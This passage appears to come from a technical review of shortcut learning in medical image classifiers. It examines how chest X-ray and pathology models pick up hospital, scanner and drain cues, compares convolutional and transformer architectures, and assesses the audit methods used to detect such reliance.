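At Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, the odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52. At the NIH's 1.2%, they are 0.012/0.988, or 0.012. If two patients' lungs look the same on X-ray, the patient from Mount Sinai should therefore get odds about 43 times higher than the patient from the NIH. The next table shows how this changes the probability of pneumonia. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the lungs' appearance is among patients with pneumonia than among those without it.

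| Likelihood ratio of the lungs | Best prediction at Mount Sinai | Best prediction at the NIH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 34.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 72% | 6% |
| 100 | 98% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 99.98% | 99.2% |

When the lungs look moderately suspicious, the hospital determines whether the model predicts likely pneumonia or probably nothing. If the signs in the lungs are unmistakable, the prediction is close to certain at either hospital. The odds still differ by a factor of 43, but getting that factor right barely reduces the network's loss.

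For pneumonia, the lungs usually provide weaker evidence than the hospital does. The networks achieved an AUC of about 0.80 within Mount Sinai. If the evidence from the lungs follows bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy patients, that AUC means a typical sick patient's lungs raise the odds of pneumonia only about 4 times as much as a typical healthy patient's, compared with a factor of 43 from the hospital. For enlarged hearts, Viviano and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.93 when sick and healthy patients came equally from both sources, which corresponds to a factor of almost 80 under the same assumption. This would explain why Zech saw less use of cues such as the hospital for enlarged hearts than for pneumonia.

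A model can lower its loss considerably by recognising the hospital, without using the lungs. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai collections, a model with no information about any image would do best to predict the overall rate of 10.3% every time, for an average loss of 0.331. A model that could identify only the hospital would predict 34.2% or 1.2%, depending on the hospital, and its average loss would be 0.224, about a third lower.

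The same formula fits the engineered cohorts, in which internal AUC rose as the hospitals' rates diverged. When the rates are 9.9% and 0.1%, the odds of disease for identical lungs are about 110 times higher at the first hospital. At 9% and 1%, they are about 10 times higher. In the balanced cohort, identical lungs have the same odds at both hospitals, so recognising the hospital does not improve the prediction. Under complete confounding, the odds are infinite for one source and zero for the other, so no evidence from the lungs can change the best prediction.

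The assumption about lung evidence is not quite true of these data. Mount Sinai's labels were looser, so a faint haze was stronger evidence for the label there than at the NIH. The first term therefore also depends on the hospital, and the factor of 43 is only approximate. This does not weaken the argument, because the hospital then affects the best prediction in two ways. Even with equal prevalence, a network might still predict better by recognising the hospital and weighting the same haze differently at each one.

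Sometimes an image reveals its source only partly. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the general formula for data from several environments, such as hospitals. The best prediction for an image x is

P(disease | x) = Σ_h P(disease | x, h) P(h | x),

an average of the predictions for each hospital, weighted by how likely the image is to come from it. If the source is obvious, one weight is close to 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. An architecture that was slightly worse at recognising the source would blend the two hospitals' rates a little and would still use the cue. With F1 scores above 90% for all three architectures on real pixels, the differences that Dack and Dai found are too small to remove the incentive.

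### Preferences built into a network

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, name two built-in preferences that convolutional networks have and transformers lack: they combine neighbouring pixels first, and they respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. Both properties help a convolutional network find a letter R just as much as a small area of pneumonia. A transformer can connect any two image patches from its first layer, but this ability is no more specific to disease.

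Zech and colleagues similarly criticize standard networks for containing no information that pneumonia occurs in the lungs. They suggest this could increase reliance on confounders but did not test the idea.

Training on everyday photographs does not give a transformer the missing preference. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a transformer trained only on ImageNet photographs. Each of its 12 layers has 12 units, called heads, that run the attention operation in parallel. In 123 of 200 X-rays from Cohen's COVID-19 collection, one head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre. On one X-ray with text in that corner, the head put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch, compared with the 0.5% each patch would get if attention were spread evenly. When the researchers painted over the corner with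 texture from the surrounding image, the head's attention to the centre rose by half in the affected X-rays and stayed the same in the others.

They then trained the whole transformer further on chest X-rays, and the head still favoured the corner in 125 of the 200 images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the loss never penalises attention to the text because the text predicts disease in the training data. But attention that had no effect on the loss would also persist. The researchers also switched the head off in a transformer trained on CheXpert, which changed 4.9% of the predictions for X-rays with the corner effect and 5.2% for the rest. Switching off three heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the diagnosis may not have depended on the text. The study therefore shows that a transformer picks out corner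 text before it has seen any X-rays and still does so after further training, but not that it uses the text as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

Datasets in which several cues predict the label equally well give more direct evidence of which cues networks prefer. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple feedforward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer on images of coloured shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label every time. They then tested the networks on images where the cues disagreed. All three architectures followed colour almost perfectly. The feedforward network and the transformer ignored the other cues, while the ResNet made some use of them. On photographs of faces, all three favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age.

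Scimeca and colleagues attribute the common order to the simplicity of the cues. Far more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple rule. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of it in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, which relied only on the simplest feature even when the others predicted the label equally well.

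A network can rely on a cue even when another feature predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), a ResNet-18 relied more on a feature that covered more pixels than on a smaller, more predictive one. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the easily available feature.

These experiments used toy images and faces, so we can only infer what they imply for X-rays. A hospital's marker looks nearly the same in every image, and a scanner signature covers every pixel. But pneumonia varies in size, place and density, and it overlaps the ribs and heart. When Zech and colleagues reduced their network's features to the few combinations that varied most between images, the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did. All of this suggests that common architectures learn to recognize the hospital more easily than the disease.

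### Tests that repeat the confounding

An architecture that resisted the cue would look worse on an internal test. If lung evidence means the same thing at every hospital, a detector that used only the lungs and had an AUC of 0.80 within each hospital would also score about 0.80 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test. The DenseNet-121 that Zech and colleagues trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on that test. A developer choosing between them by internal score would reject the lung-only detector.

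In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that such a comparison can be misleading. They trained a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer to name one of four shapes, each filled with a texture that usually matched the shape. One test kept this match and the other broke it.

| Network | Accuracy, texture matches shape | Accuracy, texture conflicts with shape | Share of conflict images named by texture |
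|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.4% | 5.6% | 87.9% |
| Transformer | 100% | 3.8% | 93.7% |

The conflict test shows that both networks had learned the texture and that the transformer relied on it slightly more, even though it appears to be the better shape classifier on the matched test.

Most published comparisons for COVID-19, including COVID-Net's with ResNet-50 and VGG-19, resemble the matched test. Dhont and colleagues instead swapped the sources of sick and healthy patients for four convolutional networks. Rafferty and Rajan trained on each of four public collections in turn and tested on all of them, using only PA images so that the X-ray projection could not explain a difference. Experiments like these, which depart from common practice, can test whether architecture helps.

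### Finite data and the order of learning

The log-odds formula describes the best possible prediction, but real networks train on a limited number of images for a limited time and may never reach it. The cue a network learns first can therefore depend on its inductive biases, which its architecture can affect. This is the most serious gap in the argument.

Marty and colleagues treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. A rule has a fixed cost, which is the number of bits needed to describe it, and a running cost for every label it predicts badly. With N training images, the preferred rule is the one that minimises

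cost of the rule + N × average excess cost per label.

When N is small, the fixed penalty for complexity dominates, so the network learns the simplest rule. As N grows, better predictions can outweigh the penalty for a more complicated rule. More data can therefore move a network from a crude shortcut to the real signal, or back towards a shortcut if the best predictor combines the real signal with a complicated cue to the environment.

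The researchers found both changes with handwritten digits. In one experiment, the digit's colour was an easy but less reliable cue, and networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew. In the other, a column of pixels at the edge held one of many watermarks, which predicted the label well but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on shape at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. Across different settings, the training set sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

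A rule that is easy for one network to learn may be hard for another, so a design that made hospital cues hard to learn and lung disease easy would delay the shortcut. But a network with 7,000 weights can recognise the source of a photograph, and three very different architectures can recognise the source of an X-ray, so hospital cues appear to be easy for all of them to learn. A larger training set would not help either, as long as knowing the hospital improves the best possible prediction.

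A network that initially relies on the right feature may later switch to another. Park and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on photographs overlaid with textures unrelated to the object. On images where texture and object conflicted, the networks output the object's class 30.5% of the time and the texture's class 6.8%. The researchers then continued the training on images whose texture predicted the object. After one pass through these images, the networks output the object's class 4.7% of the time and the texture's class 82.7%. After 48 passes, they always output the texture's class.

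Finite training can also lead a model to rely on a shortcut that the best predictor would not use. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always gave the correct label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but had values ten times as large. The rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but when they reversed the shortcut so that it agreed only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%.

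Training favours the smallest weights that keep every example a safe distance from the boundary between classes, and an input with large values needs only a small weight. The model therefore used the shortcut for most examples and memorised noise to get the exceptions right. A network might likewise learn the marker even if the lungs alone showed enough for every diagnosis. The problem thus extends beyond the log-odds formula, but this result does not point to architecture as the remedy, because the model had no layers to redesign. Puli and colleagues reduced the effect by changing the loss.

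### Blindness to part of the image

A developer can prevent a network from using a marker by covering the corners of the image or giving the network only the lungs. The argument's first premise then fails for that marker, because the network can no longer read it. This is useful with any architecture because it changes the input. Methods that train a network to ignore the background are also useful with any architecture.

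Diffuse cues remain even when everything outside the lungs, heart and large vessels is removed. On images masked this way, the three architectures that Dack and Dai tested still identified which collection an image came from, with F1 scores of 92% to 99%. A network unaffected by the hospital would have to give the same output for the same lungs regardless of the machine, the processing and the patient's position. Mathematics does not rule out such a design, but convolution and attention do not provide it.

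### Equal scores and different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an internal test but behave differently elsewhere. The loss and the data do not determine which of these models a developer gets, so the architecture might.

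One of their examples is a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained it ten times, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The ten networks had similar AUCs on the standard test of 3,712 images, but their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training. When predicted risk was compared with the observed disease rate, two of the networks gave nearly identical results on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different results on the new one.

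Random starting values can thus change how networks with the same architecture behave on a new machine. A single ResNet that outperforms a single transformer at a new hospital may do so by chance, so a fair comparison needs several training runs of each. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on images from unfamiliar scanners, with three runs per architecture in each training group.

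D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which the best predictor for the training data has to use the misleading feature. The pooled pneumonia data are a structural case, because a network that ignores the hospital has a higher loss than one that uses it. The two networks are not equally good solutions, so the choice of architecture has less influence on which one training produces. Architecture can matter more when the disease is so plain in the image that knowing the hospital barely improves the prediction, or when the hospitals have similar disease rates.

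Architectures do differ measurably. Ghosal and colleagues found that transformers resisted misleading backgrounds better than convolutional networks after training on a very large collection of photographs, but worse after training on a smaller one. This result is compatible with all five premises, because one network can rely on a cue less than another and still rely on it. Architecture can matter, but the argument shows that changing it gives no reason to expect a network to stop relying on the cue.

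## Experiments comparing architectures

An architecture that relies less on hospital cues than others should usually lose less accuracy when the hospital changes. Rafferty and Rajan compared seven convolutional networks by training each one separately on the NIH collection, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, then testing it on all four datasets.

### Seven convolutional networks on four collections

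The networks were ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-101, DenseNet-161, EfficientNetV2-S and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Rafferty and Rajan chose them because the best entries in a recent chest X-ray competition had used them. Each network learned to predict six labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax, enlarged heart, lung cancer, fluid around the lungs and no finding. They kept only PA images and used fewer images with the more common labels. This left each collection with between 14,180 images (CheXpert) and 35,892 (MIMIC-CXR).

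The table gives the lowest and highest AUCs among the seven networks for some of the pairings. Each AUC is an average over the six labels.

| Training → test | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest → PadChest | 0.923 (ConvNeXt-S) | 0.944 (DenseNet-161) |
| PadChest → NIH | 0.806 (ResNeXt-101) | 0.830 (ResNet-50) |
| PadChest → CheXpert | 0.533 (both ConvNeXts) | 0.646 (DenseNet-161) |
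| NIH → CheXpert | 0.484 (ConvNeXt-S) | 0.538 (ResNet-50) |
| MIMIC-CXR → NIH | 0.475 (EfficientNetV2-S) | 0.741 (ConvNeXt-B) |
| MIMIC-CXR → PadChest | 0.485 (ResNeXt-101) | 0.860 (ResNet-101) |
| CheXpert → PadChest | 0.543 (ResNeXt-101) | 0.880 (ResNet-101) |

All seven networks trained on PadChest did well on unseen PadChest images. Their scores fell by 0.11 to 0.14 on NIH images and by 0.30 to 0.39 on CheXpert images. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pairing of training and test datasets matters more than the choice of network.

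Their published AUCs allow a rough check of this conclusion, with 84 external results from seven networks and 12 pairings of different collections. The pairing accounts for about 63% of the variance in these results. Differences between the networks' average scores account for about 5%, which chance could easily produce. The remaining 32% comes from individual networks scoring unusually well or badly on particular pairings.

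The conclusion therefore holds on average, but scores sometimes differed greatly between networks. After training on CheXpert, ResNet-101 scored 0.880 on PadChest, higher than its 0.816 on CheXpert, while the shallower ResNet-50 scored 0.590 on PadChest. After training on MIMIC-CXR, the two scored almost the same on PadChest, at 0.860 and 0.841.

This irregular pattern suggests chance in training more than a lasting advantage of one design. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, so their results cannot separate the effect of a design from the chance differences between training runs that D'Amour and colleagues found.

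The small number of pneumothoraces in PadChest also adds noise. The selected images included only 48, so about five were in the test set, yet the AUC for pneumothorax counts for a sixth of the average. This noise cannot explain all of the 0.34 difference in average AUC between the networks trained on CheXpert, because even a change from 0 to 1 in the AUC for pneumothorax would move the average by only 0.17.

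The networks' thresholds also transferred poorly to other collections. Rafferty and Rajan set the thresholds on the training collection and kept them for the other three. Average specificity, the share of patients without a finding whom the network correctly clears, was at least 0.549 in every internal test and at most 0.440 in every external one. At worst, networks flagged nearly every patient. ConvNeXt-B trained on MIMIC-CXR, for example, had a sensitivity of 1.000 and a specificity of 0.003 on PadChest.

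### Reasons for the losses

Rafferty and Rajan's source classifier, a DenseNet-161, identified the four collections with an F1 score of 0.993. This shows that a network trained on pooled collections could learn to recognise the source. It does not explain the losses in the table, because each disease network was trained on a single collection, and a signature shared by every image in that collection cannot separate its sick patients from its healthy ones. Any shortcuts these networks learned must have come from differences within a collection, such as machines, departments or chest drains. The networks may also have lost accuracy because the new images looked unfamiliar.

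Poor labels are another possible cause. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert and agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15% to 45%.

The drops in performance between collections do not closely follow differences in labelling. The same program labelled CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, yet networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored between 0.498 and 0.582 on CheXpert. The NIH and PadChest labels came from different programs that read reports in different languages, but networks trained on either collection scored at least 0.72 on the other.

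### Transformers on images with altered contrast

Rafferty and Rajan did not test a transformer. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) compared two convolutional networks (DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34) with two transformers (a standard vision transformer and a Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image). They trained all four models on 76,205 CheXpert images, then changed the brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (the rendering of mid-greys) of the test images.

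When image contrast was altered, the transformers' true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold changed much less than those of the convolutional networks. The AUCs of all four networks usually stayed about the same, so the altered contrast must have raised or lowered the estimates for sick and healthy patients together. Such a shift preserves the ranking of patients but changes how many a hospital would flag.

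The vision transformer's advantage depended on pretraining, the training a network receives before the medical task. When Islam and colleagues started the transformer from random weights instead of weights learned on ImageNet, it became much less stable. They suggest that pretraining may contribute more to stability than the architecture does.

These stress tests change every image the same way regardless of diagnosis, so they measure how well a network performs on images that look unfamiliar. Shortcuts, however, arise when appearance predicts the diagnosis in the training data. A transformer that is stable after training on CheXpert could still learn to rely on contrast if trained on COVIDx, where contrast differed between the COVID-19 images and the rest.

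The architectures performed almost equally well on unaltered images from another hospital. Across sex and race groups in MIMIC-CXR, both DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 for "no finding" and 0.88 to 0.90 for fluid around the lungs.

These scores also cast doubt on how much the choice of training and test datasets alone determines performance. Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet-161, trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, had an average AUC of only 0.561. If it had matched the DenseNet-121 of Islam and colleagues on the two labels above, its AUC on the other four would have averaged about 0.41, which is worse than guessing. The gap is similar for networks trained on the NIH collection and tested at Stanford, where Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 scored 0.824 and Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet-161 scored 0.516.

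The two DenseNets are similar, so most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected, labelled and prepared the images or trained the networks. For example, Islam and colleagues used almost seven times as many CheXpert training images. Such choices may matter more than the network or the pairing of hospitals.

### Transformers and misleading backgrounds

Ghosal and colleagues tested reliance on a misleading cue more directly, using everyday photographs. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, contains images of birds pasted onto other backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird over land.

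The researchers compared three sizes of vision transformer with three convolutional networks based on ResNet. They pretrained both kinds on either 1.3 million or 12.8 million photographs, then trained them on the birds. The table gives each network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate.

| Pretraining photographs | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
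|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 71.7–89.3% | 75.1–80.5% |
| 1.3 million | 41.8–46.7% | 60.3–64.9% |

With the larger pretraining set, the largest transformer beat the largest convolutional network by 9 percentage points, but with the smaller set it trailed by 16. The larger set doubled the transformer's accuracy, from 44.6% to 89.3%, although the two versions also differed in how the researchers varied the training images. Pretraining therefore mattered much more than architecture.

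The transformer's advantage is smaller on another measure. Ghosal and colleagues pasted each bird onto both kinds of background and measured how often a network that was right about one image gave the same answer for the other. The largest transformer did so 93.9% of the time, and the largest convolutional network 92.9%.

Ghosal and colleagues found that transformers learned more from counterexamples, such as the few images of waterbirds over land. When the researchers removed 90% of these images from training, a small convolutional network did little better than guessing on that group. A small transformer's performance declined more gradually, but it also relied more on the background.

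A completely confounded medical dataset has no counterexamples, but the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data had some, including more than 1,300 NIH images labelled pneumonia.

The Waterbirds experiments show that a well-pretrained transformer can make better use of a clear feature, but they do not show that it would stop using a cue that still helps. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the answer, so a network that recognises every bird gains nothing from the background. In pneumonia detection, identifying the hospital improves predictions whenever the lungs are ambiguous, so a model might continue to use that cue even after training on many counterexamples.

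Ghosal and colleagues attribute part of the transformer's advantage to attention across the whole image. When they let each patch attend only to nearby patches, accuracy on the hardest group fell. But they imposed this limit only after training, when the network had already learned to use distant patches. Losing access to those patches might have lowered accuracy even if long-range attention did nothing to prevent shortcuts.

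### An attention head drawn to the corner

In an ImageNet-trained transformer, Muhumuza and Kalenzi found an attention head that favoured the top-left corner in 62% of 200 X-rays from Cohen's COVID-19 collection and 79% of 200 NIH images. They found a similar head in each of two other transformers, DeiT-Base and ViT-Large. These heads favoured the corner in 88% and 80% of images from the COVID-19 collection, respectively.

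The X-ray in which a single patch drew over a third of the head's attention was an extreme case. In the X-rays where the head favoured the corner, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of its attention on average. They would have received 4.6% if its attention had been spread evenly.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with a flat grey square, but the square itself attracted attention. They then inpainted the corner, filling it with texture from its surroundings, and attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 images.

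The attention head evidently responds to something in the corner, but it may not always be text. The researchers grouped the X-rays by where the head attended, not by whether they contained text. The corners it attended to had more local contrast than the others but did not differ significantly in edges, although letters normally add many edges. The head may therefore respond to contrast in general, including the contrast of a laterality marker or the image border.

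The head's preference persisted after further training on X-rays, but this training used only 200 images, far fewer than developers of medical classifiers normally use. The experiment does not show how training on tens of thousands of images would affect the preference.

In the transformer trained on CheXpert, switching off this head, alone or with two others, had no selective effect on the X-rays where it gave more weight to the corner. In a second transformer, trained to detect pneumonia, switching off the head changed only 0.5% of predictions.

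Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute the result to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network make up for the missing heads. This is possible, but the test with three heads is weak evidence for it. The researchers chose the two additional heads for their concentrated attention and did not show that these heads also favour the corner. Switching them off may have removed no information about text.

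A simpler explanation is that the attention head that focuses on image corners hardly affects the diagnosis. It learned this pattern from everyday photographs, so it cannot have learned it because hospital text predicted disease.

Switching off heads cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict little change. Painting over the text and checking the diagnoses could distinguish between them, because it would remove information about the text from every part of the network at once. If other parts of the network were also passing on that information, the diagnoses should change. Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corner but measured only the head's attention, whereas DeGrave and colleagues measured diagnostic performance when they swapped text between images.

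### Models trained on images and reports

Models trained on much larger and more varied data might rely less on shortcuts. CLIP-type models learn to match images with their accompanying text, so developers do not need to reduce each radiology report to a few labels. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models: MedCLIP, BioViL, BioViL-T, MedImageInsight, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP.

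The researchers tested the models on NIH X-rays with and without chest drains, without training them any further. To detect pneumothorax, they compared each model's representation of an X-ray with its representations of two short phrases, one naming the disease and one indicating no findings.

Each model's score was the area under its precision-recall curve, adjusted for prevalence so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored higher on images with drains, by between 0.09 and 0.30. According to the paper's abstract, all six did worse without drains, but in its results CXR-CLIP is an exception. CXR-CLIP could barely detect pneumothorax (its AUC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45), so the exception is not a sign of robustness.

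The gaps are consistent with the drain shortcut seen in convolutional networks, but they don't prove it. Pneumothoraces that need a drain may also differ in size or visibility from those that don't. Pedersen and colleagues found when they probed MedCLIP that some of the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax are wrong. If the shortcut is real, learning from whole reports could strengthen it, because radiologists often describe the drain and the pneumothorax together.

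The six models also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture. It does show that training on images and text has not reliably removed the gap.

Sourget and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the models' representations of images to predict the patients' sex, age and race. A small neural network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97, even though two-dimensional plots of the same representations showed no clear separation. They caution that a model can encode such information without using it for diagnosis. This also applies to studies that look for information about the hospital in a model's representations.

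### Medical centres in pathology models

Researchers have studied hospital signatures in large pretrained models most extensively in pathology. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and scan them, and both the stains and the scanners vary between medical centres. Pathology foundation models learn from large collections of these images, mostly without diagnostic labels. They turn each small patch of tissue into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which a simple classifier can predict a diagnosis. Most of them are vision transformers.

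*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), one of the first comparisons, tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five centres and five types of cancer. For each patch, it took the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2.

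Using the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could identify the centre a patch came from with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the type of cancer. When a classifier that used the nearest patches got the cancer type wrong with Phikon-v2, the closest misleading patches came from the same centre as the test patch more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the centre had no influence.

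*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a larger benchmark, PathoROB. Its robustness index ranges from 0, where features of the medical centre dominate, to 1, where biological features dominate. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

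Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, gave each patch its own score. They measured its average distance to the nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other centres (d_same), and to the nearest patches with another diagnosis from the same centre (d_other). The score is

(d_other − d_same) / (d_other + d_same).

The measure is positive when patches with the same diagnosis are closer together than patches from the same centre, and negative when the reverse is true. The table shows results for some of the models on Camelyon, a collection of images for detecting tumours.

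| Model | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for centre | Median score | Patches with a score of 0 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-B | 97.3% | 99.9% | −0.09 | 73.7% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

All 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues tested encoded the centre, with accuracies of 91% to 100%. DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs, also encoded it, so a network does not need to train on pathology images to pick up differences between laboratories. A model's accuracy at detecting tumours is a poor guide to how much the centre dominates. Hibou-B and Hibou-L detected tumours about equally well, but their median scores for centre dominance were far apart.

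Grisi and colleagues then tested whether these differences lead to shortcuts. They trained simple classifiers on each model's embeddings and gradually strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis in the training data, much as Zech and colleagues did with their five groups of patients. Classifiers built on models with higher median scores lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets when the test patches came from centres in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new centres.

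The choice of pretrained model can therefore change how much damage a confounder does. This is the strongest evidence here that the dataset is not the only factor. But every model was affected. Even Virchow2's representations of about one patch in eight did not reflect the diagnosis more strongly than the centre.

Encoding the hospital does not always harm a classifier. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) includes a test on embeddings from DINOv2, Phikon and Phikon-v2, from which the hospital could be predicted with AUCs of 0.978 to 0.999. The researchers rescaled the embeddings within each hospital until a simple classifier could no longer identify it. At hospitals left out of training, the task AUC stayed almost the same for DINOv2 (0.877 before and 0.872 after) and fell from 0.977 to 0.929 for Phikon. It should have risen if reliance on the hospital had been the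 main problem, though the rescaling may also have removed useful information about the tissue.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that 12 pathology foundation models handled altered images and unfamiliar data better than ResNets did. However, foundation models also differ from ordinary ResNets in how much tissue they were trained on and how they were trained, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from architecture. Medium-sized models did as well as larger ones or better, so size alone was not decisive.

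Changing the training while keeping the architecture fixed gives a cleaner comparison. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes further training that reduces the influence of stains and scanners on the embeddings. This training raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366. The models with the lowest initial scores tended to gain the most, and most models ended up close to 0.9.

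## How audits found the cues and what they can miss

An audit can test whether a cue is present in the images, whether the model encodes it, and whether the diagnosis depends on it. A model encodes a cue if another program can recover the cue from the numbers the model computes while producing a diagnosis. For example, every X-ray may carry a hospital's signature, and a pneumonia model may encode it, without the signature affecting any diagnosis. A model has learned a shortcut only if its diagnoses depend on the cue, but several common audit methods test only for presence or encoding.

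### Whether the cue is in the image

Auditors usually test whether images contain cues to their source by training a classifier to predict that source. These classifiers are nearly always right for chest X-rays and do well in other specialties too. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s and vision transformers to tell apart skin photographs from two collections, and both architectures were right 99% of the time. Both were right 91% of the time on microscope images of lymph nodes from two groups of medical centres. The original skin photographs measured 600 × 450 pixels in one collection and 1024 × 1024 in the other, so shrinking them all to 224 × 224 may have left a recognisable difference.

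A source classifier tests only whether images contain traces of their source, not whether a diagnostic model uses them. It also requires a record of where each image came from, and it does not show which trace made the source identifiable.

A cue can lead to a shortcut only if it also predicts the diagnosis. When hospitals have recorded the cue, researchers can check this without using the images. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used a simple statistical model to predict diagnoses in PadChest from patients' birth year, sex and X-ray projection. Its AUC was 0.77 for enlarged hearts, 0.72 for fluid around the lungs, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia. An imaging model that barely beats these scores may be getting little from the anatomy. Even a much higher score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the model could be using a cue that nobody recorded.

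### Whether the model encodes it

Researchers can test whether a trained diagnostic model encodes a trait such as age by freezing the model and training a probe to predict the trait from its internal features. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this with networks that detect fluid around the lungs in NIH X-rays. The probe's estimates of the patients' ages were off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age every time would be off by 13.6 years, and a network trained to estimate age was off by 6.4. The diagnostic networks therefore encoded age weakly, even though they had not been trained to do so.

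ShortKit-ML, a software toolkit from Cajas and colleagues, includes more than 20 detection methods, many of which need only a model's embeddings. It looks for information about an attribute A in the embeddings E that the diagnosis Y does not already explain. In symbols, the condition is

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Each method gives its own verdict, and the toolkit counts how many agree.

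Cajas and colleagues tried 13 of the methods on embeddings of CheXpert images from seven models, including convolutional networks and transformers. Six to eight methods flagged the patient's sex, depending on the model. But three of the 13 also flagged artificial data that contained no cue. Of the other ten, three to five flagged sex.

Requiring several methods to agree reduces such false alarms but can miss weak cues. On artificial data, requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree produced no false alarms, but it would have missed the weakest planted cue, which only five methods flagged. In the main analysis of MIMIC-CXR, no attribute reached the seven-method threshold.

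Linear probes in the toolkit detected sex but not race, although several other methods flagged race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the models encode race less directly, in a form linear probes cannot detect. A negative probe result is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. The team tested only sex, age and race, not hospitals or scanners. The encoded information may hardly affect the diagnosis, as with the attention head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi found.

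### Varying what the model encodes

Brown and colleagues showed that networks can encode patients' ages about equally well but rely on age to very different degrees. They made one training set in which patients with fluid around the lungs were about 11 years older than the others, and another in which the ages roughly matched. They then compared networks from the two sets that had similar probe errors for age, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age for networks trained on the matched set, and by 47% per decade for those trained on the biased set.

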